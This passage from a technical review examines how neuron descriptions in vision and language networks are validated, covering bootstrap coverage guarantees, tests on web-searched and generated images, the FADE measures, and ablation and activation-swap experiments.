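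Hall and Miller also found that the ordinary bootstrap often identifies the possible ranks correctly, even when it gets their probabilities wrong. This is a good reason to report every label that won a vote and to treat the vote shares as a rough guide.

### Does the set contain the right label?

Yan and colleagues go further and claim to guarantee a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, which they call the desired concept. They assume that this concept is in the vocabulary and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by at least Δ.

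A labelling run is certain to return the desired concept if every measured score is within Δ/2 of the truth. By the earlier bound, the probability p that a run on fresh data fails to return it is at most 2|C| exp(−nΔ²/2). When 1,000 concepts are scored by accuracy on 10,000 images, p is at most 0.7% for a lead Δ of 0.05 and at most 67% for a lead of 0.04. For a lead of 0.03, the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on p.

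With 500 images in the union, a concept's IoU must lead by 0.21 to keep p at 5%. A lead that large requires an IoU of at least 0.21, but Mu and Andreas's single-concept labels averaged 0.059. So the guarantee doesn't cover most labels of this kind.

There is also a mistake in the formula for combining the K runs. Working it out from the beginning takes only a few steps. The set contains at least t of the K votes, which leaves at most K − t for all other concepts. If the desired concept is outside the set, it therefore received at most K − t votes, and at least t runs must have failed. If the runs are independent, the probability that fewer than t fail is at least

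P(desired concept in set) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to t − 1

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. The paper's main text has the same terms but stops the sum at K − k − 1, where k is the number of votes in the set. The end of the proof in the appendix also stops there but swaps p and 1 − p. The error seems to begin in an intermediate step, which uses the probability of at most a certain number of successes where the argument needs at least that number. In February 2026, the paper's submission history still listed only the original version of 19 December 2025, with both forms in it.

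The difference is large. These are the guarantees for K = 100 and p = 5%:

| Formula | Set with 95 votes | Set with all 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 44% | 0% |
| End of the appendix proof | almost 0% | 0% |
| Derived above, if the runs are independent | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Without assuming independence | 94.7% | 95% |

Under independence, the main-text formula gives a valid lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label, but the bound is lower than it needs to be. It also falls as the set gains votes, reaching zero for a label that wins all 100 runs, even though adding labels to a set cannot make it less likely to contain the right one.

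The corrected formula errs in the other direction. For a set with 95 votes, it puts the chance of missing the desired concept below one in 10¹⁰⁰, which is absurdly small for conclusions drawn from 10,000 images. The formula assumes that the votes are independent, which would be true if the analyst collected 100 new datasets but isn't when all 100 are redrawn from the same one. If the original sample happens to favour the wrong concept, most of the redraws will too.

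The last row of the table avoids this assumption. On average, at most Kp runs fail, so by Markov's inequality the probability that t or more fail is at most Kp/t. With these numbers, that is 5/95, or 5.3%. But a single run already returns the desired concept with 95% probability, so the 100 redraws add nothing to the guarantee. The value of p must also apply to redraws. A redraw's errors are typically about 1.4 times those of a fresh dataset, because it varies around a sample that itself varies around the truth.

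The bootstrap is still worth running because it shows which labels have close rivals, but the evidence doesn't justify attaching a coverage probability to the result.

Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024) offer a weaker guarantee in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*. They also redraw the data and return a set of winners, but their set includes every candidate that a small change in the vote shares would put clearly ahead. With shares of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, for example, it contains the last two candidates. They prove that after removing one data point at random, the new set will probably still share a member with the old one.

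This guarantee needs no assumption about margins or distributions, and it holds even if the right answer isn't among the candidates, because it rules out only a complete change in the answer. Nobody seems to have applied it to neurons. It would take far more than 100 redraws, because the proof includes an error term of about 118/(Bε²), where B is the number of redraws and ε is the size of the change in vote shares that the set allows for. With ε at 0.2, reducing this term to 3% takes about 100,000 redraws.

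### A label can be stable and wrong

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a robust explanation should help to uncover a faithful one. The argument has some merit. A label that wins on nearly every new dataset drawn from a distribution is probably the best concept on the list for that score and distribution, while one that changes with every draw is a product of chance.

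But the best concept on the list may still be a bad description, and the votes show only which label won. In the earlier example where "horse" was missing from the vocabulary, "saddle" would win nearly every redraw because no other concept came close. The bootstrap set would contain only "saddle", and more data would make that wrong label even more stable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* helps to explain why, because it separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility. Applied to neurons, they are:

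- Estimation error, where the label varies from sample to sample.
- Misspecification, where even the best available concept fits badly, as "saddle" does.
- Non-identifiability, where several labels fit equally well, as "bird" and "flying bird" did.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when someone takes a high IoU as proof that the network uses the concept.

Redrawing the probe data measures the first problem. It may also reveal the third problem if the votes split between two labels, but not if the labels tie exactly and the software always breaks the tie the same way.

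Lee and colleagues' view gets less support than it seems to from the paper they cite, *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021). Yin and colleagues propose stability as one of several notions of faithfulness, so they don't treat it as independent evidence of faithfulness. They also report that conclusions about how faithful an explanation is can vary substantially with the notion used. They studied explanations of a model's predictions, not descriptions of its neurons.

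The best counterexample comes from Lee and colleagues' paper. They imagine a translation model whose training data mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors, and a neuron that makes the model choose masculine words. "Doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well on these data, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. They acknowledge that both descriptions are reproducible and that only new kinds of input can decide between them. If "robust" means that a description also holds for female doctors and male nurses, robustness is good evidence of faithfulness. A bootstrap can't test that kind of robustness, because its resamples can't include a female doctor if the original data have none.

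## Does a description survive tests on new inputs?

A neuron's description can be treated as a hypothesis that predicts how active the neuron will be on inputs nobody used to write the description. To find out whether a neuron responds to "doctor" or to "male", for example, an analyst has to find or write sentences about female doctors. If the description is "doctor", the neuron should be active on new sentences about doctors and inactive on sentences about everyone else. Many tests check only the sentences about doctors, because examples of a concept are easy to collect and the non-examples are unlimited.

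### Searching the web for the label

An image search is an easy way to find new examples. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tested 29 neurons from the last hidden layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. They used concept induction, which draws on a hierarchy of Wikipedia classes, to find concepts for each neuron. They then searched Google Images for these concepts and counted how many of the pictures activated the neuron. Eleven neurons were active on more than 90% of the pictures for their concepts, and ten were active on fewer than 1%.

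The group took the high percentages as support for the labels, but had no percentages for other pictures to compare them with. A neuron that is active on 99% of pictures of chairs and ceilings may be active on 99% of all pictures. This is a real possibility because the group had selected neurons that were active on more than half of the original photographs. The search results were also unreliable. A search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch model, which the group left in.

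Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, added a comparison:

1. Label each neuron using the photographs that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples, and those that activate it to at most 20% as negative ones.
2. Download a hundred or more pictures for each label from Google Images.
3. Run four fifths of them through the network. The label counts as confirmed if at least 80% of them activate the neuron.
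4. Compare the remaining fifth with pictures for the other labels, using a Mann–Whitney test. This test ranks all the activations and checks whether the label's own pictures tend to rank higher.

Neuron 1, labeled "crosswalk", was active on 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (89%) and on 29% of the other pictures. On the held-out fifth, its average activation was 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for everything else. The crosswalk pictures that did not activate it were mostly computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign.

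Thirty of the 50 labels failed to reach 80%, although all 50 had fitted the original photographs almost perfectly. The label for neuron 60, "paper towels and jar", scored 0.999 out of 1 on the original photographs, but none of the 87 new pictures activated the neuron. Part of the reason is that the score, much like accuracy, counts negative examples that lack the concept as successes, so a label can score well when positive examples are scarce.

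The group put labels from GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect through the same test:

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Neurons that also passed the statistical test | Distinct labels among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The paper's text gives 19 distinct labels for concept induction and 12 for GPT-4, but its detailed results add up to 18 and 14. One of GPT-4's two failures may also result from a misprint, because a z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not the printed 0.164. Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction because it produced more distinct labels. That reason is debatable, because three neurons that all detect bathrooms should all have the label "bathroom".

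Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and photo collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 passed the statistical test. Six of the 32 had the label "snowy mountain", one of the ten scene types the network had learned to recognise.

Passing the statistical test doesn't show that a neuron is selective. In the 2024 study, neuron 43 was active on 96% of pictures for its label, "central reservation", and on 85% of the others, yet its p-value was below 0.00001. A small p-value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is. The neuron responded about twice as strongly to pictures for its label, so the label is informative, but knowing only that the neuron was active reveals very little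 about whether a picture shows a central reservation.

### How often the "building" neuron responds to other things

"Building", the label for neuron 0, was the only concept-induction label that failed the statistical test. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured how often this neuron and others respond to pictures without their concept. They used four cut-offs: activation above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's highest recorded activation.

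| Label | Neurons that must all be active | Concept pictures above zero | Other pictures above zero | Others above 20% | Others above 40% | Others above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 89% | 72% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| Buffet | 62 | 84% | 33% | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 99% | 70% | 27% | 7% | 1% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 81% | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The 89% figure for building pictures includes any activation above zero, which is a very low threshold. Captions in the earlier study describe the same figures as activations above 80% of the maximum, but that can't be right. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) reports a maximum of 10.90 for neuron 1, so the 80% threshold would be 8.72. The median activation on crosswalk pictures was only 4.13, so 91% of them can't have been above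 8.72.

The percentage of other pictures falls as the cut-off rises, but the percentage of building pictures must fall too, and the main results give it only for the lowest cut-off. The earlier study allows a rough estimate of this fall. Among pictures for other labels, neuron 0's median activation was 1.50, and only 40% of these pictures were above 20% of the maximum. So 20% of the maximum must be more than about 1.50, and 40% of it more than about 3.00. The median for building pictures was 2.00, so a cut-off of 40% of the maximum probably excludes more than half of them, along with most of the other pictures.

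Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because the comparison pictures came from searches for other labels, including "skyscraper" and "fire escape", and many of these pictures presumably show buildings.

Dalal and colleagues use "recall" for the share of concept pictures that activate the neuron, 89% in this study. Oikarinen and colleagues would call this precision. Dalal and colleagues also say that the neurons have low "precision", which in their usage should mean that few of the pictures that activate a neuron show its concept, but they don't measure this. Their "error margin" is the share of pictures *without* the concept that activate the neuron, here 72%.

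The difference matters because they take a 12% error margin for "buffet" to mean that at most about 12% of detections are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet. Neuron 62 is active above the 20% cut-off on about 1,225 of the 9,900 other pictures and on at most 84 of the buffets, so at least about 94% of its detections are wrong. An analyst cannot tell from the error margin how often to trust a detection without also knowing how common buffets are.

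Combining neurons works much better than relying on one. Neuron 54 is active on 70% of pictures for labels other than "skyscraper", but all four skyscraper neurons are active together on only 13%. They are also active together on fewer skyscraper pictures than neuron 54 is alone.

To check the error margins, the group returned to ADE20K, the source of the original labels, and paid people to add missing annotations to 1,050 of its images. The share of other images above the 20% cut-off fell from 45% to 6% for "building and dome". This drop fits the suspicion that the Google comparison pictures contained buildings, although the two collections differ in other ways. But the share rose from 12% to 26% for "buffet" and from 7% to 16% for "crosswalk", so an error margin from one collection is not a safe upper limit for another.

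The share was significantly lower on ADE20K in 72 of 132 comparisons. The group then tested only these 72 again and found lower shares, which adds almost nothing because they had selected the comparisons for that result. A later version of *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* argues that differences such as the one for "buffet" strengthen the findings. This is hard to accept, because the number for the buffet neuron contradicts them.

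### Drawing the description

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a neuron's description by using it as a prompt for an image generator. This avoids having to find existing pictures of something like "curly dense coat", which image search handles poorly and few collections annotate. *CoSy* runs the generated pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, then compares the neuron's activations on the two sets using two measures. The first is AUC, which here is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control photograph. The second is the difference in mean activation, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

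The group first tried the test on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. For 50 such neurons in each of four image classifiers, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. So the test easily distinguishes a correct description from an unrelated one.

They then scored descriptions of hidden neurons near the end of six networks. CLIP-Dissect had an average AUC between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network, and INVERT between 0.73 and 0.96. INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC. MILAN averaged only 0.44 to 0.65. *LINE* (2026) still uses CoSy as a benchmark.

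A description can get a high AUC and still be very incomplete. Suppose a neuron is active on 500 of 10,000 control photographs, and only 20 of those 500 show a carton. If every generated picture of a carton activates the neuron, "carton" still gets an AUC of at least 0.95. This helps explain why CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.95 on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 here, but had an average correlation of only 0.16 in the crowdsourced comparison.

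*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses generated pictures to choose descriptions as well as to score them:

1. Keep a neuron only if the 99th percentile of its activations is more than ten times the median. This removes neurons that respond about equally to everything.
2. Take the 20 images that activate the neuron most, crop each to the most active region, and sort the crops into clusters. Use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting concepts for each cluster.
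3. Generate pictures of each concept and measure its activation rate, the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more than 99% of the probe images do.
4. Discard every concept whose activation rate is below the average, and calculate the average again for the rest.

"Curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both came from the same neuron's top images, but the first had an activation rate of 98% and the second only 26%. The verification step can therefore rule out a bad guess.

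The main comparison is less convincing. For the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, the method's average activation rate was 86%, while six earlier methods scored between 45% and 58%, a result the researchers describe as about 1.5 times the previous best. But discarding the concepts below the average necessarily raises the average, and the researchers apparently didn't apply this filter to the other methods.

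| Method, choosing from 3,000 common words | Activation rate, penultimate layer | Similarity to the correct label, output layer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% | 0.787 |
| *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, without verification | 72.9% | 0.766 |
| *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, complete | 86.3% | 0.791 |

Without the filter, the method scores about 1.3 times as high as CLIP-Dissect. For output neurons, where the correct answer is known, the complete method and CLIP-Dissect perform almost equally well. The method has a large lead only on the measure it uses to select its answers. Testing the selected concepts on newly generated pictures would make the comparison fairer.

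The activation rate partly reflects selectivity, because the neuron can exceed the cut-off on only 1% of the probe images. But 1% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is 500 images, the equivalent of ten classes. The description could fit only a small minority of those 500 images and still have an activation rate of 98%.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

The methods so far follow a fixed procedure. A person who suspected that a neuron responded to stripes would instead try a picture of a striped shirt and choose the next picture based on the result. Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent designed to work this way, in 2024. According to *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, it combines software tools by itself to run repeated experiments on neurons in vision models. In principle, such an agent can look for inputs that would refute its current description.

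So far, this freedom has not produced clearly better descriptions. In the crowdsourced comparison, MAIA's descriptions scored lower than CLIP-Dissect's. *Beyond Top Activations* also reports that, even with GPT-4o in place of the original model, MAIA's first run returned no description for about 10 of 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 and about 20 of 100 in a transformer. Several open models couldn't run MAIA because they failed to write working code or lost track of the images. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. A stronger model would still need to look for evidence against its own description, which the set-up doesn't guarantee.

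### Four measures for language models

A single score can't tell an analyst what is wrong with a description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four separate measures for descriptions of neurons and other features in language models:

- Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough to produce activating text. A language model writes examples of the concept, and the score compares their activations with those for random natural text. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, so it is 0 when the two groups are indistinguishable.
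- Responsiveness uses only natural text. A language model rates whether each passage contains the concept, and the score, calculated like clarity, compares the activations for passages with and without it.
- Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether the passages with the highest activations contain the concept and nothing else does. It is an average precision, so unrelated passages near the top lower it.
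- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model produce more text about the concept.

In one of their examples, a feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural passages that activate the feature contain the word. Clarity is low because a language model that writes about belts mostly writes about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature. The generated text showed that the description was too broad. The natural passages didn't show this, probably because few of them mentioned ordinary belts.

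Tests on natural text can also find problems that tests on generated text miss. The description of another feature correctly names its main concept, but the feature also responds to unrelated things, so its purity is low. Testing only examples of the main concept would not have revealed this.

Puri and colleagues applied the measures to existing descriptions of 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated by a model whose training favoured high simulation scores. Many of these descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. The group's new descriptions had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity.

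The measures depend on the model that rates the passages. The cheaper GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, but on only 45% of those it rated as partly containing it. FADE discards passages that the rating model labels as partial matches, and so does *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which reuses the measures. This removes the least reliable ratings, but also many of the borderline cases that would test a description hardest.

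Because the clarity score takes an absolute value, a feature that is consistently *less* active on the concept gets the same score as one that is consistently more active. This is deliberate, since a neuron can encode a concept through low activations, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell the two cases apart.

### What generated inputs can miss

Generated inputs are good for separating things that only happen to occur together. If a neuron responds to cartons but is labeled "cat", a generator will mostly draw cats without cartons, and the label will probably fail. Generated inputs are less useful when the described object always has the feature that the neuron actually responds to. Every good picture of a zebra has stripes, so CLIP-Dissect's "zebra" label for what is probably a stripe detector would pass.

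Typical examples may also favour descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on dogs, 6 on cats and 0 on everything else. "Dog" gets a higher mean activation difference than "pet", although "pet" is the better description. This is partly because the score doesn't penalise "dog" for leaving out cats. But if the generator draws every pet as a golden retriever, even a better score can't show how the neuron responds to cats. Nobody seems to have measured the strength of this bias directly, and the "belt" example shows that typical examples can also expose descriptions that are too broad.

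Sometimes the generator can't draw the description. MILAN's descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", and Kopf and colleagues think this contributed to its low scores. They add that a description nobody can picture is a poor one anyway. That is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" could be exactly right for a neuron in an early layer. It is therefore unclear whether the low scores they found for early layers come from bad descriptions or bad pictures.

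Networks may also respond differently to generated pictures and photographs of the same thing. Kopf and colleagues found only a small difference for output neurons, which were slightly more active on the generated pictures. Hidden neurons may respond less consistently. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports suppressed neurons and lower average activation when an InceptionV3 network processes pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. A correct label could therefore fail a test that uses generated pictures.

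The problem is likely to be worse for specialised images. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, the average activation rate was 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes and 75% for one trained on satellite images, which the generator produces poorly. The rate for CLIP-Dissect's labels fell from 57% to 43%. An analyst who works with X-rays should probably collect real scans rather than generate them.

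### A sequence of checks

These results support testing a description in four steps, starting with the cheapest. The crosswalk neuron can serve as the example.

1. Use held-out data. Score the description on images from the original collection that played no part in choosing it, including a random sample of images without crosswalks. Report the share of crosswalk images that activate the neuron and the share of other images that do, both at the same cut-off. This catches descriptions that fitted their own examples by chance.
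2. Use a second dataset and keep its results separate. Someone should check the annotations, since a search for "edifice" can return watches and a picture labelled "fire escape" can show a building. The crosswalk neuron's false alarms more than doubled between Google Images and ADE20K at the 20% cut-off, and pooling the two collections would have hidden this.
3. Try near misses. For the crosswalk neuron, these include roads without crosswalks, striped shirts and crosswalks seen from unusual angles. Dalal and colleagues noticed that several of the other pictures that activated this neuron showed parts of roads, so "road" is a serious rival. The analyst can find, edit or generate such pictures, but a person should confirm what each one shows.
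4. Add a random-unit control. Run the same pictures through other neurons in the layer and through random mixtures of neurons. If crosswalk pictures activate most of them, an activation rate of 89% is weak evidence for this neuron's label. Then label the random mixtures with the same procedure and put those labels through the first three steps. CoSy's random labels are a related control, but they change the description and keep the neuron. In BERT, annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, so a description can pass every test on new inputs without showing that the neuron is a special unit of the network.

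## Does the label say what the neuron does to the network's output?

A label can correctly describe what activates a neuron without describing the neuron's effect on the output, which depends on its outgoing weights. If those weights are all zero, even a perfect horse detector has no effect. If they are positive for "farm" and negative for "beach", a horse in the image shifts the output from "beach" towards "farm". The same images activate the neuron in both cases, so its activations on a probe dataset cannot be used to distinguish them.

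Someone who labels a neuron "horse" may be claiming that horses activate the neuron, or that the network uses the neuron to produce its output when the input contains a horse. Researchers call this the difference between information a network encodes and information it uses. Checking the label on new inputs tests only the first claim. To test the second claim, an analyst has to change the neuron's activation and see how the output changes.

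### Removing an activation or swapping it

If a neuron's activation is normally about 5, ablating it by setting the activation to zero may make later layers fail only because they never received a zero from it in training. An alternative is to set the neuron to its average value. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried both on image classifiers and found that using the average did more damage than using zero. Their networks used ReLUs, so zero may have been the normal value for many of the neurons.

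An interchange intervention replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose a language model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and an analyst thinks one of its neurons encodes the year.

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. Leave everything else alone.
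3. See whether the answer changes to 2001.

The two interventions can give different results, depending on what the neuron does:

| What the neuron does | Answer after ablation | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| It alone carries the year | Wrong | 2001 |
| It signals that a number should come next | Wrong | 2024 |
| It is one of three copies of the year, and the model follows the majority | 2024 | 2024 |

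Ablation can't distinguish the first two cases because both neurons affect the answer, but the swap can because the second neuron has the same activation for both prompts. Neither method reveals the third neuron's role when the analyst changes only that neuron.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, first by observing activations and then by swapping them. For the first test, the researchers randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Those 1,700 neurons had the most confident descriptions and made up about 0.6% of the model's neurons.

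For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence using each one. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions. The researchers, like Oikarinen and colleagues, call this precision. Only 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fit its description, which is the recall. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired neurons with descriptions at random, so the descriptions contain real information, though they are often wrong.

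The researchers counted any activation above zero as active, a demanding standard for descriptions that GPT-4 wrote from the strongest activations. Some of the text that didn't fit the descriptions may have activated the neurons only weakly. Weak activation can't explain the other error. If a neuron is completely inactive on more than a third of the strings that should activate it, raising the threshold can only increase that share.

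Some of the mistakes had a clear pattern. One neuron, described as responding to "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended to be inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to major ones. In a sample of 100 descriptions with errors of this kind, at least six involved opposites. Most of the remaining errors involved text that was unrelated to the description but formed its own coherent concept, which suggests that many of the neurons are polysemantic.

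For the second test, the researchers used interchange interventions on common concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, which together covered 27% of the descriptions. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres. They swapped activations between 256 pairs of prompts and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

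They swapped groups of neurons rather than single ones, taking between 1% and 100% of a layer at a time. Since each layer has 6,400 of these neurons, even the smallest group had about 64. They chose the groups in three ways:

- at random
- by the confidence of GPT-4's descriptions that the neurons represent the concept
- by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test prompts.

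On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about the same effect as randomly chosen ones. The exception was numbers, where they did better than chance but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour as expected on any task tested.

This is strong evidence against using GPT-4's descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence against input-based labels in general, because the successful method also selected neurons by what activated them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the layer's causal effect. The successful method had the advantage of access to the test prompts, but its results suggest that poor descriptions are part of the problem.

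The failure of single neurons is also hard to interpret, because it could occur if a neuron had nothing to do with the concept or if hundreds of neurons carried the concept together. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to detect a description's concept from groups of neurons, classifiers using 16 random neurons reached an F1 of 0.69, nearly as high as the 0.73 for those using 16 neurons with matching descriptions. Information about these concepts is evidently spread widely through the layer.

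### Are selective neurons important?

In image networks, Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on horses and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss (a measure of its error) increased.

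Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. More selective units in the CIFAR-10 network thus tended to matter less. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

Labels may still be useful for predicting effects, because the measure of importance covers all classes together. Removing AlexNet's bed unit, for example, mainly hurt recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels. A horse unit that matters only for horses will look unimportant in a network with a thousand classes, even if its label perfectly predicts which images it affects.

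Combining layers can also hide a relationship. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that neurons carrying more information about the class seemed to harm performance across the whole network, but that this information correlated positively with importance within each layer. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It can arise here if the neurons in one layer are more informative than those in another but also more redundant.

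Evidence from language models is mixed too. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe one study in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected a model's ability to detect sentiment, and another in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

Bau and colleagues provide the best evidence that labelled units can matter to a network's output. In their scene classifier, the four units whose removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four of the layer's 512 units lowered the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts and other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Guessing would give 50%. Removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only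 from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units left in the layer, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy.

But the group selected these units for their importance before looking at their labels, so the experiment shows that important units can have sensible labels, but not that a unit labelled "snow" will be important. The group did find, more generally, that units among the four most important for many classes tended to have higher IoUs.

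In their image generator, the group selected units by label. Removing 20 "tree" units erased more than half of the tree pixels from generated pictures of churches and left other objects intact. Activating 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, including where there had been windows, but not in the sky. The labels predicted these effects well, but they had an advantage because they were already based on the output. A generator's units are active before the picture exists, so the group had labelled them by what appeared in it.

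### Choosing neurons by what they encode

Researchers often look for important neurons by training a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a class from the activations. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (*Much Easier Said Than Done*, 2022) checked whether probes and ablation pick out the same groups of units in four image networks. They divided the units in each layer into 16 equal groups based on their selectivity for a class and their average activation. They trained a probe on each group, then ablated the group and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of classes.

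The two methods agreed only weakly. Probes worked best on the most selective groups, including units that responded to everything except the class. Ablating the group that was both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. In AlexNet, removing one such group moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places on average, while no group's removal moved "junco", a kind of bird, by more than 60.

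Part of this pattern may come from ablation itself, because setting an activation of 10 to zero is a larger change than setting one of 0.1 to zero. Even so, the pattern involves the size of a unit's activations, which a typical label leaves out. Network Dissection sets a separate threshold for each unit, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten wouldn't change its IoU with any concept, but it could greatly change the output if the later weights stayed the same.

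Other studies found more overlap between what neurons encode and what the network uses. In *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), ablating the 10% of neurons that a probe ranked highest for an important background variable changed a network's estimate of a treatment's average effect much more than ablating a random 10% did. *Are All Neurons Created Equal?* compared probing with interventions for 12 grammatical attributes in a multilingual version of BERT, and concluded that the information neurons encode and the information the network uses overlap but are not the same.

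*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025), a master's thesis written at a Harvard laboratory, examined this question in ten highly selective neurons, one at a time. The neurons came from a late layer of CLIP with 2,560 channels, and their labels included "fire", "sailboat" and "mushroom". All ten scored at least 0.999 for distinguishing images of their concept from other images, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

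Bocini measured each neuron's causal impact by setting its activation to zero, then to double its original value, and recording how far the vector that CLIP produces for the image moved, relative to the vector's length. The impact scores, which are on a compressed scale, ranged from 0.084 for the mushroom neuron to 0.310 for the one labelled "fashion model". Undoing the compression gives average shifts of about 9% and 37%, so neurons with practically identical selectivity can differ fourfold in their effect.

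A caption in the thesis gives the "Arabic alphabet" neuron as an example of perfect selectivity with "zero causality", but its impact score in the table is 0.207, slightly above the average of 0.187. All ten neurons had some effect. The experiment included only selective neurons, so it can't show whether they matter more than unselective ones. The impact score measures how far the vector moves but not in which direction, so a neuron labelled "mushroom" would score just as high if it pushed the vector equally far towards "sailboat".

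### Describing a neuron by its output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing what output a neuron promotes as well as what activates it. One example concerns a learned feature rather than a single neuron. The feature is active on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

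Their simplest method, VocabProj, reads the effect from the weights. An active neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector, v, to the model's internal state. The model's last step compares that state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, so the analyst can compare v with the same vectors:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

W_U is the table of token vectors, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. The neuron directly promotes the tokens with the highest values in w. For example, ignoring the rescaling, if v is (2, 0) and the vectors for "war", "bird" and "peace" are (3, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 2), their dot products with v are 6, 0 and −2. The neuron therefore promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". A language model then writes a description of the neuron from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

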